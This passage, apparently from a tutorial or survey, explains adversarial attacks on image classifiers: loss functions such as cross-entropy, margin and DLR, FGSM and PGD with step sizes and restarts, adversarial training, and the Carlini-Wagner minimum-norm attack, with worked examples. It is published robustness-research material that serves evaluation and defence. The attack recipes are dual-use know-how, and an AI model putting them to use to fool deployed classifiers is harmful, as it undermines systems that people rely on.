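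The exact gradient still points in a useful direction, but it is too small for the computer to store. The targeted loss still gives a usable gradient in this example. With the third class as the target, the loss is 400, and the attacker's push on the logits becomes (−1, 0, 1, 0). The margin loss becomes −200, and its gradient grows a hundredfold without changing direction.

Croce and Hein proposed a loss that does not depend on scale at all, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). With z_(k) for the k-th largest logit, it is

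DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the DLR at −0.5, since −2/4 becomes −200/400. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it either. The DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier predicts the correct label, and is positive once another class has the largest logit.

The version for a target class t has a different denominator:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

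In the example, the targeted DLR is −4/4.5 ≈ −0.89. The original denominator would not work here because the target is the third-highest class, so the ratio would be −4/4 = −1 and would stay at −1 unless the order of the logits changed. A positive targeted DLR guarantees an error, but the network may not output the target class, because the formula compares the target only with the correct class. For logits of (1, 3, 2, 0), the loss is +0.4, although the network outputs the second class instead of the target, the third. This guarantee is enough for Croce and Hein, who use the loss to find any error.

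Croce and Hein demonstrated the scale problem on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy and a budget of 0.031 on 1,000 images, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits does not change the predicted labels, but it made the same attack far more effective.

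Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss or DLR also made PGD more effective. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered test images correctly, and PGD with cross-entropy reduced this only to 78.94% at every step size tried. The best PGD run reduced accuracy to 40.21% with the margin loss and 44.45% with DLR. DLR was also more sensitive to step size on this network, and with small steps it reduced accuracy only to 57.45%. Its advantage is that it fails less badly. On individual networks, DLR left accuracy up to 21 percentage points lower than the margin loss did, and never more than 5 points higher.

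An attacker can also keep cross-entropy and correct the scale of the logits. One method divides them by the gap between the two highest, treating that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. Both versions of the example then become (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0), with a cross-entropy of 0.46. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed the rounding errors and derived a further multiplier to minimise them in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. In their tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the corrected loss beat ordinary cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR.

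Logits can also be too small. Dividing the example's logits by 10 gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0), and cross-entropy then raises all three rival logits by similar amounts instead of concentrating on the largest of them. An attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplies the logits of one defended network by 10 to get a stronger gradient.

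A very large perturbation budget can reveal that an attack's objective is failing. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports that a cross-entropy attack with an L∞ budget of 255/255 did not bring one network's accuracy down to 0%, even after extensive tuning. No classifier can withstand so large a budget, so the failure was due to the attack. The researchers switched to what they call a modified DLR loss, which is the margin loss because it has no denominator.

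### Seven objectives on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f in the penalty formulation. Their average case uses a random target. They also attacked every wrong class, taking the easiest target as the best case and the hardest as the worst case. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they approximated the best and worst cases with 100 random targets.

The comparison used 1,000 attack instances on MNIST. For each instance, the researchers tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 optimisation steps per value. They also tested three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. The figures below, for six of the seven objectives, come from the version that keeps each pixel in range by writing it as a tanh function of a free variable. Each entry gives the mean L2 norm of the successful perturbations, followed by the success rate.

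| Objective | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin, cut off at zero | 1.94, 100% | 3.47, 100% | 6.03, 100% |
| Logit margin, smoothed | 1.96, 100% | 3.53, 100% | 6.20, 100% |
| Cross-entropy | 2.46, 100% | 4.35, 100% | 7.76, 100% |
| Probability margin, cut off at zero | 4.55, 80% | 3.22, 44% | 2.93, 18% |
| Probability margin, smoothed | 4.54, 77% | 3.47, 44% | 3.09, 17% |
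| Shortfall of p_t below 0.5 | 5.01, 86% | 4.03, 55% | 3.55, 24% |

Cross-entropy always succeeded, but in the average case its perturbations were 25% longer than those of the best logit margin. The probability margin, which compares probabilities instead of logits, failed on more than half of the average-case attempts. Its mean perturbation length of 3.22 is lower than the best logit margin's 3.47 only because the mean excludes those failures, which is also why its mean falls as the targets get harder.

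Carlini and Wagner attribute the differences to the constant c. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, they found that the target's logit rises almost linearly, so the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. As in the linear example, the search does not move until c exceeds the inverse of the slope. They report an average slope of 2^−20, about a millionth, at the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A c of about a million is enough to start the search but is far too large once the curve steepens. The steps then mostly increase the target's probability and do little to keep the perturbation small. With the logit margin, the slope changes much less, so one value of c can work throughout.

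This explanation suits objectives that use probabilities directly. Carlini and Wagner extend it to cross-entropy, where it fits less well because of the logarithm. At the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), the slope of −ln p_t with respect to the target's logit has magnitude 0.984. The magnitude falls to about 0.5 when the target's logit ties with that of a single rival. The cross-entropy slope is therefore steepest at the start, so something else must account for at least part of the 25%.

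Later results show that the ranking depends on the formulation. In fixed-budget attacks on 29 adversarially trained networks, Xie and colleagues found that a probability margin beat cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on every network, lowering accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points more than the best of those three. Their attack has no constant c, and each step uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so a slope of one millionth works as well as a slope of one half unless the computer rounds it to zero. This probably explains why an objective that failed so often in the penalty formulation did well here.

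### Rivals that take turns

The logit margin has a weakness in targeted attacks, because it pushes down only the class that currently leads. In *Constrained Gradient Descent*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) followed one CIFAR-10 image whose target was class 7. Classes 8 and 9 alternated in the lead, each rising while the attack lowered the other, and class 7 never overtook both. Such switching was common on one defended network, where 226 of 512 images had some budget at which the label switched to the same class at least ten times.

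Their minimal-difference loss adds up the amounts by which other classes exceed the target:

Σ_i max(z_i + η − z_t, 0)

The attacker minimises this sum, in which the constant η = 10^−15 stops a tie from counting as success. In the running example, the first class contributes 4, the second 2 and the fourth nothing, for a total of 6. A step lowers the scores of the first two classes together, whereas the margin loss would not act on the second until it overtook the first.

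Lin and colleagues tested the loss on seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Depending on the network, it found 0.6% to 4.5% more targeted adversarial examples than the best of cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. It did not make the other losses redundant. In 10,000 attempts on one network, it succeeded on 234 images where cross-entropy failed, but it failed on 124 where cross-entropy succeeded.

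The running example gives these values for each loss, before and after multiplying the logits by 100:

| Loss | Attacker's aim | (5, 3, 1, 0) | (500, 300, 100, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, correct class | raise | 0.149 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, target class | lower | 4.149 | 400 |
| Margin | raise | −2 | −200 |
| Targeted margin | raise | −4 | −400 |
| DLR | raise | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Targeted DLR | raise | −0.89 | −0.89 |
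| Minimal difference | lower | 6 | 600 |

Each loss misses some errors that another finds, so an attacker can switch between them during a run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss the most reliable on average, though sometimes worse than cross-entropy. Alternating cross-entropy with the margin loss or DLR always gave a stronger attack than either loss alone. Cross-entropy is also useful against randomised defences, whose outputs vary from run to run. Croce and Hein note that it keeps lowering the network's confidence in the correct class, and that an image barely across the boundary may not fool such a defence the next time.

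### Is an untargeted attack just the easiest targeted one?

Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a method that takes less computation, but is often less accurate, than running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. Any misclassified image is assigned a specific wrong class, so the smallest untargeted perturbation is also the smallest targeted perturbation across all wrong classes. But a search that starts without a target may not find it.

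Gowal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. For example, let the attacker change the input by any d between −1 and 1, and let the logits of the two incorrect classes minus the correct class's logit be −1 + 0.8d and −1 − 1.2d. The input is misclassified when either difference is positive. The first reaches at most −0.2, while the second reaches +0.2 at d = −1. The margin loss is the larger of the two differences and has its minimum at d = 0, so a search that starts to the right of zero climbs to d = 1 and fails, while one that starts to the left succeeds. Two random starts therefore find the error 75% of the time, whereas two targeted runs, one for each incorrect class, always find it.

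If a classifier is linear within the permitted region, and that region is convex, as norm balls are, then each logit difference is linear and gradient steps can reach its maximum from any starting point. But the margin loss is the maximum of these differences and can have separate peaks. Gowal and colleagues proved that one targeted run per wrong class finds the best perturbation in this setting. They also simulated a million random three-class linear classifiers with one input. Where an error existed, two untargeted runs found it 96.16% of the time, or 92.39% if only one wrong class was within reach.

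Deep networks are only partly linear, so whether targeted or untargeted attacks work better varies between networks. With equal numbers of gradient computations, targeted runs reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues to 44.05%, against 44.51% for untargeted runs. On their MNIST network, untargeted runs were more effective, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, against 88.43% for targeted runs. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network behaves less linearly near its images, so extra random starts help more than separate targets. Croce and Hein found a similar difference between MNIST and colour photographs.

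Running a targeted attack for every class takes a lot of computation when there are 1,000 classes, so attackers usually try only those with the highest logits. The class with the second-highest logit is not always the easiest target, though. In a linear classifier, the L2 distance at which class t overtakes the correct class is the gap between their logits divided by the length of the difference between their input gradients. Suppose the logits are (5, 3, 1, 0), the first class is correct, and that length is 1 for the second class and 4 for the third. The second class is then at a distance of 2/1 = 2 and the third at 4/4 = 1.

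On three ImageNet networks, Gowal and colleagues got better results by targeting just the two highest-scoring wrong classes than by running untargeted attacks with the same amount of computation. Untargeted attacks had made one of these networks, which had extra layers for removing noise, look more robust than its plain counterpart, but the two were about equally robust under targeted attacks.

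## Attacks within a fixed budget: from one gradient step to PGD

Once the attacker has an objective and a budget, the attack is a search for the permitted perturbation with the highest loss. The fastest search computes one gradient and takes one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one.

### The best single step

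Let g be the gradient of the loss at the original image x. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_nδ_n

An L∞ budget lets each δ_i take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The term g_iδ_i is largest when δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i. The best perturbation for the linear approximation is therefore

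δ = ε · sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |g_n|). Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in this way. It costs one backward pass, and a pixel value with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a two-class linear classifier, because the loss always rises as the score moves towards the wrong class. Haldar and Song (2023) confirm this algebraically in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the score's gradient changes as the image changes, so FGSM is only approximate.

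An L2 budget limits the total length of δ, so the attacker has to divide that length among the pixel values. The sum g₁δ₁ + … + g_nδ_n equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when δ points along g:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) gives the L2 version of FGSM as a step along the loss gradient, scaled so that its L2 length equals the budget. If the loss has slopes of 2 and 1 with respect to two input values and the budget is 0.1, FGSM changes both values by 0.1, while the L2 step changes them by 0.089 and 0.045.

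*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows that if the loss is locally convex, the best L2 perturbation satisfies the same formula as the L2 step, but with g computed at x + δ instead of x. An attacker can therefore apply the formula repeatedly, starting from δ = 0. The first application gives the one-step attack, and the iteration converges if 2ε times the curvature of the loss is less than the length of g.

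### An error that one step misses

Suppose an attacker may change two pixel values by amounts a and b, each at most 0.1 in either direction. Let m be the strongest rival's lead over the correct class, which is the margin loss from the previous section:

m = −0.08 + 2a + b − 30ab

The attack succeeds when m is positive. At the original image, m is −0.08 and the slopes are 2 for a and 1 for b, so FGSM raises both values by 0.1. The linear approximation predicts m = 0.22, but the product term subtracts 0.3, so m is still −0.08 and the attack fails.

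Raising a alone by 0.1 would have given m = 0.12, so the budget contains an adversarial example. A shorter step in the FGSM direction would not have produced one, because when a and b rise together, m peaks at −0.005, with both at 0.05. The attacker needs a different direction, which the gradient at the original image does not provide.

### Repeating the step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, extended FGSM into what they called the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats a smaller sign step of size α:

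x_{k+1} = Clip(x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y)))

The Clip function keeps each pixel value within ε of its original and inside the valid range. With a budget of 8 brightness steps, a value of 250 can move between 242 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one brightness step and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations, which is 10 for a budget of 8. They chose this number by rule of thumb, to reach the edge of the budget with a manageable amount of computation.

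With α = 0.04, the method solves the two-pixel example in two steps. The slope for a is 2 − 30b and the slope for b is 1 − 30a, so both change as the search proceeds:

| Step | a | b | m | Slope for a | Slope for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.008 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 2 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.20 | 3.2 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.28 | 4.4 | −2 |
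| 5 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.32 | 5 | −2 |

After the first step, the slope for b has turned negative, so the second step lowers b again and m becomes positive. An attacker who only needs an error can stop there. If the run continues, the third step would take a to 0.12, but clipping returns it to 0.10. From then on only b changes, and the search moves along the edge of the permitted square. Haldar and Song show that such movement never lowers the loss when the steps are infinitely small, but this is not guaranteed for steps of finite size.

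Iteration made a large difference on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an undefended Inception v3 network by pushing each image towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. With one step, accuracy was 30.8% at a budget of 2 brightness levels and 29.5% at a budget of 16, so the larger budget barely helped. Repeated steps reduced accuracy to 23.3% at a budget of 2 and 0.7% at 16. The objective also mattered, since the untargeted basic iterative method left accuracy at 25.9% with the larger budget.

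### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form of this search. The word "descent" fits because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. After each step, the attack projects the image, replacing it with the nearest permitted one. For an L∞ budget, *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) shows that this projection is the clipping that Kurakin and colleagues used. For an L2 budget, the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε and keeps its direction. With ε = 0.1, (0.12, 0.05) has length 0.13 and becomes (0.092, 0.038). Clipping to the valid pixel range afterwards can shorten the perturbation but not lengthen it.

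Mądry and colleagues started PGD from a random permitted point instead of the original image. Separate runs then explore different parts of the region, and a run can escape a misleading gradient at the original image, which is one form of gradient masking. In pseudocode, an untargeted attack with an L∞ budget is:

```
repeat R times:
    δ ← random values, each uniform between −ε and ε
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
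    repeat K times:
        if the label of x + δ is not y: return x + δ
        g ← gradient of L(x + δ, y) with respect to δ
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    if the label of x + δ is not y: return x + δ
report failure
```

Setting the initial δ to zero and R to 1 gives the basic iterative method. Also setting K to 1 and α to ε gives FGSM. For an L2 budget, the attacker replaces sign(g) with g/‖g‖₂, draws the random start from the L2 ball, and scales δ down to norm ε when its L2 norm exceeds ε, instead of clipping each entry to ±ε.

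A targeted attack on class t lowers the target's cross-entropy, so the sign of the step changes:

δ ← δ − α · sign(∇L(x + δ, t))

The run now succeeds only when the predicted label is t. If the targeted attacker maximises the objective, as with the targeted margin, the update keeps its plus sign. Kurakin and colleagues used the least likely class as the target because untargeted errors on ImageNet can be trivial, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog.

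Textbook projected gradient descent takes steps that vary in length with the gradient's magnitude. Mądry and colleagues preferred to use only the gradient's sign because this made the step size easier to choose. But a sign step does not shrink as the gradient approaches zero, so a run can jump back and forth across a maximum. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* notes that such steps may fail to converge even on convex problems.

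### Step size, iterations and restarts

K steps of size α can change a pixel value by at most Kα. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) therefore requires α to be at least ε/K, so that a run from the original image can reach the edge of the budget. From a random start, the opposite edge may be almost 2ε away. A common choice today, α = 2.5ε/K, allows a run to cross the whole region. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, uses it with K = 10, so for a budget of 8 brightness levels, each step is 2 levels.

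PGD can be weaker than FGSM if its steps are too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that, on two tabular security datasets, PGD was weaker than FGSM at a step size of 0.01 and overtook it only at about 0.05.

Large steps can also fail. With α = 0.1 in the two-pixel example, the first step goes to (0.1, 0.1), where both slopes are negative, and the second returns to (0, 0). The run alternates between these two points forever, and m is −0.08 at both. A step size of 0.01 succeeds after five steps, so in this example it needs more steps than 0.04 but is more reliable than 0.1.

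A PGD run with a fixed step size on an ordinary network is deterministic after its starting point, so if it returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same steps from there. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) stops such runs early. On ImageNet networks, this often cut the number of iterations by a factor of ten without weakening the attack. The number of steps needed varies greatly between images. On an undefended ImageNet network with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of ε/4, the median was three steps, but some images needed thousands.

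Adding iterations doesn't make up for a poor step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next, for 1,000 iterations on networks trained to resist attacks. They tried step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss usually stopped rising after a few iterations, below the level reached by Auto-PGD, their version that sets the step size automatically.

Restarts help when the region contains several local maxima. The two-pixel example has one at (0.1, −0.1), where m is 0.32, and another at (−0.1, 0.1), where m is 0.12. Both are errors, so the search succeeds at either one. If m had started at −0.25 instead of −0.08, the values would be 0.15 and −0.05, and only the first would be an error. With very small steps, about 35% of random starts lead to the second maximum, so a single run would fail about 35% of the time, while five independent runs would all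 fail only about 0.5% of the time.

Mądry and colleagues measured both effects on their defended MNIST network at a budget of 0.3. An image counts as correctly classified only if every run fails:

| Attack | Steps per run | Runs | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
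| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

An evaluator who stopped after one 40-step run would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least 3.9 percentage points. The accuracy in the last row may also be too high, because failing to find an adversarial example for an image does not prove that none exists.

### Adversarial training as a saddle-point problem

Researchers also use these attacks to train networks. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on each original image with the loss on its FGSM version, recomputing the perturbation as the weights changed. This made an MNIST network more resistant to FGSM and reduced its error rate on ordinary test images from 0.94% to 0.84%.

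Training on one-step attacks gave little protection against iterative ones on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 partly on images perturbed in one step towards the least likely class. At a budget of 16, this raised accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9% under the same one-step attack, but only from 0.7% to 1.5% under the iterative version.

Networks trained on FGSM images classified such images more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and they believe the resulting pattern is simple enough for a network to recognise and use to predict the label. The effect vanished when they used an iterative attack or one that did not use the correct label. High accuracy on FGSM images may therefore show only that the network has learned to recognise FGSM perturbations.

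Mądry and colleagues expressed attack and training as a single problem:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ within the budget

E denotes the average over images x and their labels y. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises the loss on each image. In the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for weights θ that minimise the average of these worst-case losses. Researchers call this a saddle-point problem because the attacker maximises the same loss that the trainer minimises.

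Adversarial training approximately minimises the worst-case loss within the budget. For each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights using the gradient on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2 brightness levels each, with a total budget of 8. They needed no restarts because each image got a new random start every time it came up in training. Each PGD step requires a full backward pass, so each weight update took eight passes instead of one. This takes a lot of computation for large images, and *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) used 53 machines, each with one graphics processor, to apply the method to ImageNet.

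If the trainer could solve the inner problem exactly, a low enough loss, such as a worst-case cross-entropy below ln 2, would rule out every error within the budget. But PGD finds only some perturbation with a high loss, and a worse one may exist.

The theory of the outer problem also has a gap. Mądry and colleagues justified the weight update with a corollary of Danskin's theorem, under which a gradient computed at the worst perturbation should give a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. They acknowledged that their networks did not meet all the theorem's assumptions. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) then gave a counterexample to the corollary itself, in which the update increases the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

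A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose two perturbations of one image have losses of 1 + w and 1 − 2w, where w is a weight now equal to 0. Both losses are 1, so the two perturbations are equally bad. If PGD returns the first, the trainer lowers w, say to −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.9, but the worst-case loss rises to 1.2 because of the second perturbation. Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected update direction that worked better early in training. However, they report that ordinary PGD training still gives better results on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, both very common components, and that current theory does not explain why.

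PGD training also required larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, although ordinary training had produced accurate classifiers of the same size. Their main CIFAR-10 network was ten times wider than the standard version. In 2017 they reported robust accuracies of 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest white-box attacks, and they knew of no earlier defence that had done as well against such a broad set of attacks. The leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench now has a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

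### The landscape study

Gradient steps are not guaranteed to find the highest loss in a deep network, because the region may contain many local maxima. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and attacked both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and continued each run until the loss stopped rising.

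The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers, and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. The maxima were about as far apart as two random points in the region would be. Along a straight line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above that of a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. The second maximum in the two-pixel example does too, since the linear approximation predicts that moving to (−0.1, 0.1) would lower m by 0.1, but the move actually raises m by 0.2.

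These results explain why PGD works well without finding the same perturbation each time. They don't rule out a higher maximum, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. If only one start in a million leads to a higher maximum, 100,000 starts have a 90% chance of missing it. In high dimensions, even a wide region can be this hard to hit at random. A box that is 99% as wide as the permitted region in each of 3,072 directions fills only about 4 × 10^−14 of its volume.

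### From resisting PGD to resisting all first-order attacks

Mądry and colleagues concluded that a network that resists PGD should resist every first-order attack, meaning any attack that relies on the loss and its gradient. Their argument runs as follows, with an unstated premise included as the third:

1. PGD runs from different random starts reach maxima with similar losses.
2. No other first-order attack will find a much higher loss than PGD does.
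3. If an attack cannot find a much higher loss than PGD, it cannot cause errors that PGD misses.
4. Therefore, a network that resists PGD resists all first-order attacks.

They added that such a network would resist all current approaches, because practitioners solve nearly all large optimisation problems in machine learning with first-order methods. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still cites the similar losses that PGD reaches from random starts as the basis for calling it a "universal" first-order adversary.

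The first premise is an observation about a few images on a few networks. The second is a conjecture, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence was the landscape study and the fact that their PGD-trained networks also withstood the other attacks they tried.

Later attacks on networks of this kind found only slightly more errors. Mądry and colleagues released the weights of an MNIST network and ranked attacks on it in a public contest, *MNIST challenge* (2017). PGD with 100 steps reduced accuracy to 92.52%, and 50 random restarts reduced it to 89.62%. The best entry, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%, which is 162 more errors on the 10,000 test images than PGD with restarts. In the companion contest, *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), 20-step PGD with ten restarts reduced accuracy to 45.21%, and the best attack by August 2018 reduced it to 44.71%. In the later AutoAttack evaluation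 on RobustBench, the CIFAR-10 network from the same paper had an accuracy of 44.04%.

It is unclear whether these gains refute the conjecture, because Mądry and colleagues did not define a "much higher" loss. The contests also ranked attacks by accuracy, while the conjecture is about loss. Several of the better entries changed the objective, such as by targeting each wrong class in turn, so they may have found errors without finding a higher cross-entropy.

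The third premise is false for cross-entropy because, as the previous section showed, a correctly classified image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* shows that the problem grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the loss can be almost 6.9 on a correctly classified image and only about 0.69 on a misclassified one. The paper proposes maximising the margin separately for each wrong class instead. An attacker who could find the highest margin exactly would find a misclassified image whenever one existed within the budget.

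Square Attack, an entry in the MNIST contest that uses random search instead of gradients, reduced accuracy to 88.25%, lower than PGD did with 50 restarts. It therefore found errors that PGD had missed, although Mądry and colleagues had expected their networks to be more robust against attackers without gradients. The result does not contradict a conjecture about first-order attacks, because those use gradients.

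The conclusion fails for some networks with other defences. On one network from the previous section, PGD caused few errors when it used cross-entropy, but with the margin loss it caused errors on almost every image. Both are first-order attacks, so resisting one did not imply resisting the other. The conclusion has held up much better for networks trained against PGD, where years of stronger attacks have lowered the original estimates by only one or two percentage points.

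## Searching for the smallest perturbation: Carlini-Wagner and other minimum-norm attacks

A minimum-norm attack shows in one pass over the images how accuracy falls as the perturbation budget ε grows, whereas PGD needs a new run for each ε. Suppose the minimum-norm attack finds adversarial examples for five images at L2 distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. Accuracy under this attack is then 40% at ε = 0.5 and 20% at ε = 1.

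Finding the smallest perturbation is harder than optimising within a fixed budget. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that a fixed-budget attack constrains δ itself, so a projection can enforce the limits. A minimum-norm attack has to satisfy a condition on the classifier's output, which no simple projection can enforce. The search may therefore end at a larger perturbation than necessary. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats the distance an attack returns as an upper bound on the true minimum, so an accuracy curve computed from these distances can be too high but never too low.

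### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues chose a target class t and minimised

c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Their optimiser, L-BFGS, estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients, and they used a version that keeps each variable within fixed bounds. For a convex loss, this method would find the closest example of the target class. Deep networks are not convex, so the result is an approximation.

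The constant c multiplies the size of the perturbation here, so increasing c shortens the perturbation but makes the attack less likely to succeed. Szegedy and colleagues describe a search for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds, but under their formula the largest such c gives the shortest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner describe the same search as one for the c that gives the closest adversarial example.

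The attack made it possible to compare classifiers by the size of the perturbation needed to cause misclassification. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues measured the average size of the changes that reduced accuracy on the training set to 0%. For a linear classifier with a light penalty on large weights, it was 0.062 per pixel (root mean square), an L2 length of about 1.7. A much heavier penalty increased this to 0.14 per pixel, an L2 length of about 3.9, but also raised the error rate on ordinary test images from 7.4% to 20%.

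### The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner attached the constant to the loss instead, and replaced cross-entropy with the logit margin, which had done best in their comparison of objectives. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f = max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ)

With κ = 0, f stops decreasing once the target's logit equals the highest of the other logits. A positive κ, the confidence parameter, makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds the highest of the others by κ.

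A linear example shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose the target's logit is 2 below its strongest rival's, and the gradient of this gap has length 4. Moving the image a distance r in the best direction closes the gap by 4r, so with κ = 0 the attacker minimises

r² + c·max(2 − 4r, 0)

While the gap is open, the slope of this expression is 2r − 4c, which puts the minimum at r = 2c:

| c | Distance r | Remaining gap |
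|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

When c is at least 0.25, the attack reaches the boundary with a perturbation of the minimum length, 2/4 = 0.5. A larger c doesn't lengthen the perturbation, because beyond the boundary f stays at zero while r² keeps growing. In the earlier example, which penalised the plain length, a c below the threshold left the image unchanged. The squared length has zero slope at r = 0, so any positive c moves the image, but a c below 0.25 doesn't move it far enough to reach the boundary. With κ = 2, the perturbation has to be twice as long, and c has to be at least 0.5.

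In a deep network, too large a c lengthens the perturbation because the first steps almost ignore distance. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but found longer perturbations. They therefore look for the smallest c that works. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the length found with the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

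The attack finds this value by binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. With 20 rounds of up to 10,000 steps, as in the comparison of objectives, it can take 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target. Using a single value of c for all images would take much less computation but work badly. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, the best c ranged from 2^−11 to 2^5, a factor of about 65,000, and it was often higher for networks with adversarial training.

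Carlini and Wagner write each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), where w is a free variable. The result lies between 0 and 1 for any w, so an ordinary optimiser can run without constraints. They also considered clipping the image after each step, but this interferes with optimisers that carry information over from earlier steps. Clipping inside the objective, their other alternative, creates flat spots where a variable far outside the range has a gradient of zero, so the search cannot bring it back.

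In practice, tanh was not clearly the best choice. With the logit margin and random targets on MNIST, the mean L2 length of the perturbation was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. One possible reason is that tanh flattens out near black and white, where most MNIST pixels lie. A small change in w moves a mid-grey pixel by about half that change, but a pixel at 0.01 by only about a fiftieth of it.

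Carlini and Wagner chose the Adam optimiser, which sets a separate step size for each variable from running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good perturbations but took longer. To avoid poor local minima, the attack can restart from random points no farther from the original input than the closest adversarial example found so far.

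The last step is to round each pixel value to a whole brightness level, since image files store only whole levels. Rounding can undo the effect of a perturbation that is only a level or two in size. If it does, Carlini and Wagner's program adjusts one pixel value at a time until the attack works again, and this always succeeded in their tests.

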